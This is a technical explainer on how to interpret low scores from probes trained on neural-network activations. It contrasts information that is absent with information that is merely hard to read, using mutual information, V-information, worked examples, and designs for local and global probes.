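# Absent or hard to read: how to interpret low probe scores on neural networks

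## What a low probe score can mean

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. To learn what a network has extracted from an input, researchers often examine the activations instead of the output. Their most common tool is the probe, a small model trained to predict one property of the input from the activations alone, such as a word's part of speech or the presence of a medical device in an X-ray. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations carry information about the property. If it predicts badly, the information may be absent, or the probe may not be expressive enough to extract it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks.

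### Activations, layers and positions

An image encoder is a network that converts pictures into vectors, which are lists of numbers. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) examines an encoder that cuts each picture into a grid of small patches and computes one vector per patch. The encoder then revises all the vectors together many times, and each round of revision is called a layer. The last layer produces a table with one row per patch, and each row is called a position. In the main experiment, the pictures showed one small target, such as a red triangle, among 10 to 50 other objects, and the property to predict was the target's colour and shape.

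A language model works in much the same way, except that its positions are tokens: words or pieces of words. Each layer adds two corrections to the vector at every position. Leaving out some scaling steps, the computation is

h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h stands for the vectors that enter the layer and h″ for those that leave it. The attention step moves information between positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately. In models that write from left to right, attention runs only backwards, so a token's vector can depend on earlier tokens and never on later ones. The last token of a prompt is therefore the only one whose vector can draw on the whole prompt, and as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, the model computes its next word from that vector. A researcher might take the vector at each word of a sentence and try to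 predict whether the word is a noun or a verb, the textbook case in *Beyond Decodability* (2026).

A probe's site is the layer and the one or more positions where the researcher records activations. Every probe score is measured at a particular site and may not hold at another.

### Training a probe and scoring it

The researcher runs the network on a few thousand labelled inputs and stores the activations at the site. The literature calls these activations frozen because the network is left unchanged. The simplest probe is linear and computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector at one position, W and b are the probe's learned parameters, and g either converts the result into class probabilities or leaves it as it is. A nonlinear probe replaces W with a small network. The probe is scored on examples it wasn't trained on, because a probe with many parameters can memorise its training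 set.

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly, and it means little without a baseline. Guessing among four equally common answers gives 25%. If the classes are unequal, always giving the same answer can produce a respectable score. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) found that a compressed language model scored 65.7% on grammaticality judgements by giving every example the same label.

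AUC (or AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example with the property than to a randomly chosen example without it, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5 however rare the property is. A probe can score 0.5 overall and still succeed within subgroups, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, their study of what shared image data reveal about people.

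For properties that are quantities, such as the weight of an object, the usual score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Negative values are possible and not even rare when the test data differ from the training data. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, report an R² of −12.3 for a probe that had to count distracting phrases in sentences unlike its training examples. R² also punishes errors of scale. Some of their other probes had a negative R² on unfamiliar data and yet still put the examples in roughly the right order.

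### What linear probes were for

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to measure how easily a linear classifier could tell the classes apart at each layer (linear separability), a more modest purpose than detecting absence. The paper compares the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe's error fell almost continuously from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block of layers.

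That fall in error cannot mean that the network gained information. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, and by the data processing inequality, such a step never adds information: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Alain and Bengio themselves concluded that deep layers hold no more information about the category than the pixels do, and that only the form of that information improves. For their ResNet-50 probes, they also averaged each channel of a layer over the whole picture to save memory, so the probe at the input received only three numbers, the mean levels of red, green and blue. Its 99% error does not mean that a photograph contains no information about what it shows.

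The same paper nevertheless suggested using probes to test whether a part of the model contains any information about a given factor, and much of the later literature took up that question. Recent surveys warn against inferring from a low score that the information is absent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, conclude that when a linear probe fails, the structure may still be present in a form that a linear map recovers poorly. Barez and colleagues list concluding "not encoded" from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

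### The causes of a low score

Information about a property is absent from a site when no probe of any kind could predict the property from the activations there. It is present but hard to read when the activations contain it but a given family of probes cannot extract it. At least seven causes can produce a low score, and not all of them fit neatly into one of these two categories.

| Cause of the low score | Is the information at the site? | Reading |
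|---|---|---|
| The input never contained the property | No | Absent |
| The network discarded it before the site | No | Absent |
| It is at another layer or position | No, but it is elsewhere in the network | Absent from this site only |
| It is at the site in a nonlinear form | Yes | Present but hard to read |
| It lies across several positions | Yes, if the site includes all of them | Present but hard to read |
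| Pooling diluted it | Yes, before the pooling | Present but hard to read |
| The probe had too little data or poor training | Unknown | No verdict until a better probe runs |

In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. A single frame contains no information about these properties, so a network that receives only one frame cannot encode them, however it is trained. A sequence of frames helps in some cases more than others. Drag affects how a gliding object slows down, and a separate network that Tan and colleagues trained on the raw observations recovered it almost exactly from glides. On stretches where the finger was touching the object, the same kind of estimator reached an R² of only 0.41, even with touch and finger-position sensors. A probe score of 0.12 on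 those stretches looks less poor when compared with 0.41 than with a perfect score of 1.

When people say that a network lacks some information, they usually mean that the network has discarded it. This certainly happens, since a classifier can work without preserving every detail of its input, but it is hard to demonstrate. Malik and colleagues compressed their language model by restricting the weights in each of 186 linear layers to three values, then trained a linear probe on the final layer to pick the right answer to four-option exam questions. The probe scored 43.76% on the original model and 26.19% on the compressed one, with chance at 25%. They concluded that the specialist knowledge was "substantially absent". They had sensibly checked that their probe could find an answer planted in linear form in artificial activations, but that check covers only linear signals, and they probed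 only one layer. The wording of a question also determines its right answer, so any activations that preserved the wording would still determine the answer. The experiment therefore measured only the information that a linear probe could use at that layer. Loss is a reasonable guess, given how well the same probe did on the original model, but the score would have been the same if the information had moved to another layer or changed form.

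Work on unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget something, shows how much the choice of layer can matter. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe a model whose makers had tried to remove the contents of certain news articles. When asked what year a television presenter had hosted a party, the model gave a wrong year, and its final layer, layer 31, suggested that the forgetting had succeeded. But a decoder that the researchers trained on layer 28 produced the correct year. Token position matters too. In "the bank of the river", a left-to-right model cannot determine at "bank" which kind of bank is meant, because it has not yet processed "river". A probe for the meaning will fail at "bank" but may succeed three words later, at "river".

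Information can also be present at the probed site in a form that no linear map can separate. Lee and colleagues cite some language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and others that place numbers along a spiral. They also describe a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers instead probed for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. Working out a piece's color from its owner requires combining ownership with whose turn it is, which is not a linear operation. Networks also seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that under this condition, called superposition, a linear probe can fail even though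 the network encodes each feature linearly.

Some properties depend on more than one position. Sharma and colleagues studied networks that process strings of nested brackets, and one of the properties they examined was the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. A probe that receives only one bracket's vector has half the information it needs, unless the network has already combined information about both brackets in that vector. The remedy is a larger receptive field, which is the set of positions whose activations can influence a prediction. This is why there are both local and global probes.

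Pooling can lower a probe's score even when one position holds all the information about the target, because the researcher averages that position with hundreds of others. If a change in the target alters M of N positions, the average moves by only about M/N of that change, or one hundredth if 4 of 400 patches change. Every irrelevant object in the picture also moves the average. Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested whether probes on the same encoder could correctly label both a picture and an edited copy with a different target, where chance was 2.8%. Probes that received a single summary vector for the whole picture got at most 3.5%, a probe that learned which patches to weight got 93.5%, and one that was given the target's location got 99.3%.

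The last cause of a low score lies wholly in the measurement. Early layers of image networks can have millions of activations per picture, and Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with so many inputs may fit its training data without generalizing to new pictures. Selecting the wrong probe can also lower the score, even when the information may not be hard to read. He and colleagues had only one to nine validation images of one kind in a set of chest X-rays, so few that their procedure sometimes selected a linear probe where a nonlinear one was better. For two encoders, the selected probes reached AUCs of 0.671 and 0.648, while using only the nonlinear probe gave 0.723 and 0.731.

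### Why an auditor needs to know which

Suppose an organisation wants to share vectors computed from photographs of faces, and first tries to remove a personal attribute from them. He and colleagues tested a standard removal method, which shifts the vectors until people with and without the attribute have the same average. On the data used for the removal, a linear probe then scores an AUC of exactly 0.5, but the method guarantees this mathematically, so the score gives an auditor no new information. On photographs of other people, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder. An auditor who concluded from these scores that the attribute was absent would approve the release, yet a small nonlinear network recovered it with an AUC of 0.863 to 0.903. Any recipient could train such a network on a modest set of labelled examples.

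An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss every low score because the information may only be hard to read. The auditor can then never clear a system, and the score becomes useless. To avoid this, the auditor needs a way to rule out the possible causes of a low score one at a time.

### Decodable does not mean used

A property is decodable when some probe can predict it from the activations. A network uses a property when its output depends on the activations that carry it. Lee and colleagues place decodability in the first half of the computation, from input to activation, and use in the second, from activation to output. A probe tests only the first half, and even there a high score can mislead. *Beyond Decodability* notes that a probe for grammatical category may succeed by relying on the identity of individual words.

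Testing whether a network uses information requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations or to the flow of information between them. In the bracket networks, Sharma and colleagues could decode the depth of nesting, but deleting the corresponding directions from the activations hardly changed accuracy. Cutting the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Further tests suggested that the deleted directions do help to steer attention, so it is safer to call them unnecessary than unused. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a similar gap between decodability and use in a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. The inference is most decodable at layer 8, where changing it has no effect, and begins to affect the output only near layer 36.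 That result comes from one model and 28 base conversations.

A network can also use a property that a linear probe has trouble reading. In the networks of Tan and colleagues, a linear probe recovered little about drag during contact, and even on glides it recovered much less than the observations allowed. Yet the glide distances that the networks forecast shortened with drag at almost exactly the true rate. In another of their networks, trained with extra targets, drag was almost perfectly readable on the same glides, but the network wrongly forecast that objects with more drag would travel further.

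## How the usable information depends on the probe

Information theory has separate measures for what activations contain and for what a probe can extract from them. Mutual information measures how much the activations reveal about a property to a predictor with unlimited computing power, while V-information restricts the predictor to a chosen family of probes.

### Entropy and mutual information

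Entropy measures how uncertain a property is before anyone looks at the activations. If Y is the property and p(y) is the probability of each of its values, then

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. In the English text that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, analysed, a word's part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. Sixteen equally common labels would have given 4.

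The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations Z. Mutual information is the difference:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

It is zero exactly when the activations and the property are statistically independent, which is the strict meaning of "absent".

Let A and B be two independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Given only A, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(A;Y) = 0, and the same is true of B. Together, A and B determine Y, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the pair has 1 bit of mutual information with Y. Two activations can therefore jointly determine a property even when neither contains any information about it alone.

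### Why later layers can be easier to read

The data processing inequality applies when the network computes a later layer, Z₂, only from an earlier layer, Z₁. Anyone who has Z₁ could then run the network from there to get Z₂ and predict from it, so Z₁ is at least as informative as Z₂.

The inequality holds only if Z₁ includes every position and no connection carries information around the layer, so it does not apply to single positions. Suppose A is at position 3 and B is at position 40, and attention then copies A to position 40. The mutual information between Y and position 40 rises from 0 to 1 bit, although the layer as a whole already had 1 bit.

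Mutual information is also hard to measure. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, mention an earlier analysis of an image network whose estimates violated the inequality at only one layer. The inequality is a theorem, so the violation presumably comes from the estimation method.

A linear probe can still do better at later layers, as Alain and Bengio found. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the picture. A linear probe cannot carry out the network's remaining layers, so it benefits when the network has already done so. Even untrained layers can help. Alain and Bengio found that random layers cut a linear probe's error on pictures of handwritten digits from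 8% to 2%, although those layers could not have added information about the digit.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on this kind of effect. One example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules alone. In the classical theory, the rules already determine everything AlphaZero worked out, but for an observer with limited computing power, the computation produced something new.

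Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard left-to-right language models, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token, before and after training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. If every prompt has its own vector, the vector determines the prompt and so contains all the prompt's information about any property. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, so the result can fail when numbers are rounded. There is no such proof for image networks, but they can also preserve much of their input. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, searched for inputs that would reproduce a given set of activations. They recovered photographs almost intact from the lower and middle layers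 of one network, even after adding heavy noise to the activations.

This makes mutual information a poor guide for auditing a language model. At the last token, it is almost always as high as it could be, however hard the property is to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct a prompt efficiently only when they have the vectors at every position of a layer, and they leave reconstruction from a single final vector to future work.

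### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited predictor with a family of probes, V. Each probe f in the family turns activations z into a probability distribution f[z] over the values of Y. It also has a default distribution, f[∅], for when it receives no activations. The definitions are

H_V(Y|Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[Z](Y)],

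H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)],

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z).

The quantity inside each average is the log loss. It is 0 if the probe gave the true answer a probability of 1 and 1 bit if the probability was one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. "Inf" stands for the lowest average that the family can reach or approach. V-information is therefore the number of bits by which this lowest average falls when the probes can use the activations.

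If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear functions that predict a quantity with a fixed spread of error, V-information is proportional to the R² of the best linear fit. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when data is processed. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. The message and its encrypted version determine each other, so both have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But if V is a family of ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted version has almost no V-information about the topic until someone decrypts it.

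When both bits of the example are at one position, the activation vector is (A, B). A logistic probe, the standard linear probe for a yes-or-no property, predicts Y = 1 with probability σ(w₁A + w₂B + c), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Its average log loss is a convex function of w₁, w₂ and c, so any point where all the slopes are zero is a minimum. When w₁, w₂ and c are all zero, the slopes are proportional to the averages of (½ − Y)A, (½ − Y)B and (½ − Y). These averages are zero because Y is independent of each bit and equals 1 half the time. The best logistic probe therefore predicts a probability of ½ for every input and gains 0 bits.

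A linear rule can still label three of the four cases correctly. "Answer 1 if A + B is more than ½" fails only when both bits are 1, so its accuracy is 75%. But that one failure can add a lot to the log loss. The logistic probe σ(2A + 2B − 1) gives the true answer a probability of 73% in three cases and 5% in the fourth, for an average loss of 1.44 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from guessing. A better-calibrated rule would give 0 a probability of 100% below the threshold and 1 a probability of two thirds above it. Its loss would be 0.31 bits lower than guessing, but no logistic probe can produce those probabilities.

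Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ran this test with two bits embedded in 64-dimensional vectors. Their linear probe was 50.1% accurate, well below the 75% a linear probe can reach, as expected when the probe has the lowest loss if it ignores its input. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply activations together, was 100% accurate. It needs only one product, because A + B − 2AB equals Y in all four cases. A network with two hidden units can also be 100% accurate, and its loss approaches zero as its weights grow, so the usable information is 1 bit.

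If A and B are instead at two distant positions, a probe that reads only one of them gains nothing, whatever its capacity. The probe needs a receptive field that covers both positions, but that isn't sufficient, since a logistic probe that receives both still gains nothing.

| Where the bits are | Probe | Usable information | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at one position | Logistic | 0 bits | 75% |
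| Both at one position | Small nonlinear | 1 bit | 100% |
| At two distant positions | Any probe of one position | 0 bits | 50% |
| At two distant positions | Logistic, reading both | 0 bits | 75% |
| At two distant positions | Small nonlinear, reading both | 1 bit | 100% |

Enlarging a family of probes cannot make its best probe worse. If U contains every probe in V, then H_U(Y|Z) ≤ H_V(Y|Z). Enlarging the family can still reduce the usable information, because U may also be better at guessing Y without the activations. Suppose that Y equals 1 in 90% of cases and that the activations determine it. Let V contain a perfect probe and just three constant guesses: certainly 0, certainly 1 and even odds. Without the activations, the best guess is even odds, which has an average loss of 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 bit. Adding the constant guess "1 with probability 90%" reduces both that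 loss and the usable information to 0.47 bits.

This cannot happen if both families contain every constant prediction. Guessing without the activations then costs H(Y) in either family, and

I_U(Z→Y) − I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|Z) − H_U(Y|Z) ≥ 0.

Ordinary classification probes meet the condition for practical purposes, because setting every weight except the constant term to zero makes their output independent of the activations. So if an auditor builds a series of probe families, each containing the one before, the usable information cannot fall from one family to the next.

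### What a success proves and a failure does not

For any probe q, the average log loss splits into two parts:

E[−log₂ q(Y|Z)] = H(Y|Z) + E[KL(p(·|Z) ‖ q(·|Z))].

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Therefore

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log₂ q(Y|Z)].

Pimentel and colleagues used this bound to show that the vectors of BERT, an early language model, contain a lot of information about parts of speech. In English, their probe reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23, so the vectors must contain at least roughly 3.4 bits. The bound holds for any probe, however complicated, if the auditor measures the loss on new examples. A test set gives only an estimate of the average loss, so a gain of a few hundredths of a bit may be due to chance.

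A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. If the loss stays at H(Y), the bound gives I(Z;Y) ≥ 0, which is always true. For example, the logistic probe on the exclusive-or gives a bound of 0 bits, although the true value is 1 bit. Accuracy can sometimes reveal information that log loss misses. If the property were independent of the activations, no rule could do better on average than always giving the most common answer, so the 75% rule would have proved that information was present.

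A series of failed probes does not show that the next probe will fail. Lee and Kondor constructed parity puzzles numbered from 2 to 8, where puzzle N requires a polynomial of degree N. Probes of every lower degree stayed at chance, while probes of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995. More data would not have helped the lower-degree probes, because they could not fit even the training examples. An auditor who stopped at degree 7 on puzzle 8 would have seen only chance scores. Some encodings, such as good encryption, cannot be read by any efficient probe.

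Spiridonov and colleagues tried to reconstruct each layer's input from its output in image networks, first with a linear decoder and then with progressively wider nonlinear ones. At layers that actually compress their input, reconstruction kept improving as the decoders got wider, so Spiridonov and colleagues treat every score as a lower bound. Comparisons between trained and random layers depended less on the decoder than the scores did. In 18 of 20 cases, the linear decoder and the widest decoder led to the same conclusion about whether the trained layer preserved more information than the random one.

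### Why a larger probe can score lower

V-information depends on the best probe in the family, but training has to find that probe from a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. If the log-probabilities stay between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N examples differs from the true V-information by at most

4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

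R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise on N examples. Larger families generally have a larger R_N. As the family grows, the usable information may rise while the share that an auditor can find with the available data shrinks.

Lee and Kondor saw this when they probed for whether a subject and a verb agree in number. The task is much like exclusive-or, since the two agree when both are singular or both are plural. They first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical features on each word, then gave the 60 resulting scores to a second probe. With activations from the language model Pythia-410m, a linear second probe reached an AUC of 0.755. It may have beaten chance because singular and plural are not equally common. A full quadratic probe, with a coefficient for every pairwise product, reached 0.872, while a restricted version, with a single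 product of two linear functions, reached 0.955. The full version can represent everything the restricted one can, but it has 1,891 coefficients and overfitted, scoring at least 0.995 on its training data. Probes that received the raw activations of both words did worse still, 20 to 32 points below the restricted one.

Even a careful search for the strongest probe can miss information that is present. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. If BERT's vectors determine the word, as they almost certainly do, an ideal probe cannot do worse with BERT than with fastText. They trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best, yet BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.23 for fastText. They attributed the shortfall to limited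 training data.

The strongest probe is the one that predicts best on new examples, which may not be the largest. When a larger probe scores lower than a smaller one, the auditor can keep the smaller probe's result, which is still a valid lower bound.

### The dispute over simple and strong probes

Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. They see no difference between a probe learning a task and the activations encoding it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues for simpler probes because a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input, so its success may be weak evidence about the network. On one language model, Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and a nonlinear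 one with 97.3%, but the nonlinear probe was much better at memorising arbitrary labels. Many researchers still use linear probes for this reason. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes were more accurate in preliminary tests but led to the same conclusions, and the main experiments use linear ones.

Probe results can mislead if researchers consider only a probe's power or only its simplicity. Pimentel and colleagues themselves show that an ideal probe would find exactly as much about syntax in BERT's vectors as in the original sentence, so it would measure the language and not the network. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) notes that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A powerful decoder might identify objects from signals in the retina, but that would not mean that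 the retina recognises objects. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) shows that if only simplicity counts, a bare code for each word's identity appears to contain more grammar than BERT. It proposes reporting the best accuracy at each level of complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a related measure, which *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes as the number of bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe that helps predict them.

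It also isn't obvious what "simple" should mean. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard assumptions, two networks with the same outputs can have final activations that differ by an invertible linear map and a shift. A family of probes should arguably perform equally well on both networks. Lee and Kondor show that the only families of limited size that do so are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as the degree-one case. Probes that may use only certain products of activations can perform differently on the two. In one test, the R² of such a probe fell to −18.3 when they changed the coordinates, although the information was the same.

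Specifying the question resolves much of the dispute. Ivanova and colleagues match the probe to the purpose of the study. They see no reason to limit the probe if the goal is to find out whether a property can be predicted from the activations at all. If the goal is to find out whether later parts of the network could easily use the property, the probe should resemble those parts. A linear probe is only a rough stand-in for them because most layers are nonlinear. A strong probe estimates something close to mutual information, while a simple probe estimates V-information for a small family of predictors.

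Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, illustrates the difference with two imaginary boxes that receive hard logic puzzles. One box outputs the solution in a code of two nonsense words, and the other outputs a serial number for each puzzle. With unlimited computation, you could work out the solution from either output, but only the first box has solved the puzzles. Hewitt concludes that mutual information is the wrong basis for probing. Pimentel and colleagues grant that simple probes may reveal whether information is in a convenient form, and they call for a rigorous measure of how easy information is to extract.

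In the exclusive-or example, both probe results are correct. The nonlinear probe shows that the position contains enough information to determine Y. But the network has stored only A and B there, and the nonlinear probe computes Y from them. The linear probe's failure correctly reflects that the network has not computed Y at that position.

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) gives another example of information that survives linear removal, like the personal attribute in the face vectors that He and colleagues tested. The study removed the linear trace of chemical composition from the vectors of several models of atoms and molecules, then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A linear probe had an R² of about −0.003, while gradient-boosted decision trees, a strong nonlinear method, reached between 0.68 and 0.95. The study calls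 the higher scores inflated and recommends linear probes. Linear probes are reasonable for measuring what is linearly accessible, but not for checking whether the information is gone.

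## Building linear, local and global probes

Probes differ in how many positions they read and how complicated a function they can compute. The running example here is an image encoder with a 14-by-14 grid of patches and a 768-dimensional vector for each patch. Each layer has 196 positions, and hᵢ is the vector at position i. The property is a yes-or-no question, so each probe computes a number s and predicts "yes" with probability σ(s), where σ is the logistic function.

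In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They describe a probe as a transformation at each position followed by an aggregation across positions. The transformation provides much of the probe's capacity and the aggregation sets its receptive field, so an auditor can vary capacity and receptive field separately.

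### Reading one position

A linear probe at position p computes

s = w·hₚ + b.

It has 768 weights and one constant, or 769 parameters. A small multilayer network at the same position computes

s = v·ReLU(Ahₚ + a) + b,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If A has 256 rows, the count is 768 × 256 + 256 for the hidden layer and 256 + 1 for the output, which makes 197,121. The network can multiply the linear probe's capacity by a large factor, but its receptive field is still one position.

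### Reading a neighbourhood

A convolution reads a k-by-k square of positions around p:

s = Σ_δ w_δ·h₍ₚ₊δ₎ + b,

where δ runs over the k² offsets in the square and each offset has its own weight vector. Zeros stand in for neighbours beyond the edge of the grid. With k = 3, the probe has 9 × 768 + 1 = 6,913 parameters and is still linear. To make it nonlinear, the auditor computes 256 such sums, applies ReLU and adds a linear output, for a total of 1,769,985 parameters.

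Stacking convolutions widens the receptive field. One layer reaches (k − 1)/2 positions in every direction and each further layer extends the reach by the same amount, so after L layers that move one position at a time (stride one) the field is

1 + L(k − 1)

positions wide. Two 3-by-3 layers cover a 5-by-5 square and three cover 7 by 7. Seven layers give a width of 15, enough for a patch in the middle of the grid to reach every other patch, but a patch in the corner needs 13 layers. Stacked layers without ReLU between them collapse into one linear map, and with ReLU every extra layer also adds capacity. An auditor who wants a wide but linear probe should therefore use one large kernel. A 5-by-5 kernel has 19,201 parameters.

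When a property belongs to the whole input, a local probe needs a rule for combining its scores. One design from Kramár and colleagues averages the scores within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. Every token can influence the result, but the evidence for a high score must fit within one window.

Language researchers have widened a probe's field in steps before. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) compared a probe of single words, a convolution over one or two neighbours on each side, and a probe of a full language encoder. Their purpose was different, though. They wanted to find out how much of the encoder's advantage came from distant words, so they applied the convolution to word vectors that contained no context.

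### Reading all positions

A single-query attention probe learns where to look. It has a query vector u and computes

αᵢ = exp(u·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u·hⱼ), z = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ, s = w·z + b.

The weights αᵢ are positive and sum to 1. If u·hᵢ is 8 at one patch and 0 at the other 195, that patch gets 94% of the weight. If u is zero, every patch gets a weight of 1/196 and the probe is the same as a linear probe of the average. The query adds 768 parameters, for a total of 1,537.

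Those few parameters can raise accuracy considerably. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared linear and attention probes on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Switching from a linear to an attention probe raised accuracy from 76.0% to 79.3% on a large encoder that had learned by filling in hidden patches (MAE), but only from 77.3% to 77.8% on DINO, whose training favours a good summary of the whole picture. On a smaller MAE encoder, accuracy was 66.7% with the plain average, 71.7% with a single query and 75.6% with 64 queries and an extra learned projection.

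Kramár and colleagues credit the single-query version to Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), at least for language models. Tenney and colleagues had already used learned attention to pool the words of a phrase in 2019, although their probe could not attend to anything outside the phrase. EleutherAI added a learned bias towards the beginning or end of the text. With an extreme bias, the attention probe becomes a last-token probe, so in principle it should never do worse than one. But on one collection of datasets it was not clearly better, presumably because training did not find the right weights.

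Attention over all positions does not make a probe universal. The sign of s is the sign of Σᵢ exp(u·hᵢ)(w·hᵢ + b), a sum with one term per position, and no such sum can compute the exclusive-or of bits at two distant positions. For properties that depend on how positions relate, the auditor can use a small transformer, in which the positions exchange information before the final readout:

xᵢ = Phᵢ + eᵢ, y = Layer(x), s = w·mean(y) + b.

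P reduces each vector to, say, 128 numbers, and eᵢ is a learned vector that marks position i. Layer is an attention step followed by an MLP, as in a language model, except that attention runs in both directions. With an MLP of 512 hidden units and the usual scaling steps, this probe has 321,921 parameters.

It is easy to forget to give a transformer probe position vectors. Without them, the probe can use the layout of a picture only if the frozen activations encode where each patch was. In *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, Wang and Zhang (2026) shuffled the patches before they reached a probe of this kind, and its accuracy did not change. A local probe that uses convolution always has access to the patches' relative layout, so it may find something that a transformer probe without position vectors misses.

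A global probe should also include any summary position, such as the CLS token, an extra vector in many image encoders that belongs to no patch. On photographs of 200 bird species, Wang and Zhang found that a linear probe of the CLS token in the encoder DINOv2 was 89.5% accurate, while a small transformer, a stronger probe but given only the 256 patch vectors, reached 83.6%.

### Separating capacity from receptive field

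When an auditor replaces a linear probe with a small convolutional network, the new probe reads nine positions instead of one, and it also gains a nonlinear step and has about 2,300 times as many parameters. If the score improves, the information may have been spread over neighbouring patches, or it may have been at the original position in a nonlinear form. The auditor can separate these explanations by running both a linear and a nonlinear probe at every receptive field. The numbers in the grid are parameter counts for the running example.

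| Positions read | Linear | One hidden layer of 256 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 769 | 197,121 |
| 3 × 3 | 6,913 | 1,769,985 |
| 5 × 5 | 19,201 | 4,915,713 |
| All 196 | 150,529 | 38,535,681 |

If accuracy rises across a row, the probe needed a nonlinear function. If it rises down the linear column, the probe needed more positions. For some properties, such as an exclusive-or of bits at neighbouring patches, accuracy rises only when the probe is nonlinear and also reads more positions.

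The separation is imperfect because a linear probe that reads more positions also has more weights to fit. The auditor can check for this effect by comparing the 3-by-3 network with a one-position network that has 2,299 hidden units. The two have about the same number of parameters, so parameter count alone cannot explain a difference between them. The auditor can also retrain the convolution with the correct central vector but with neighbours from a different picture. This keeps the parameter count the same and should remove any gain that depended on the real neighbours.

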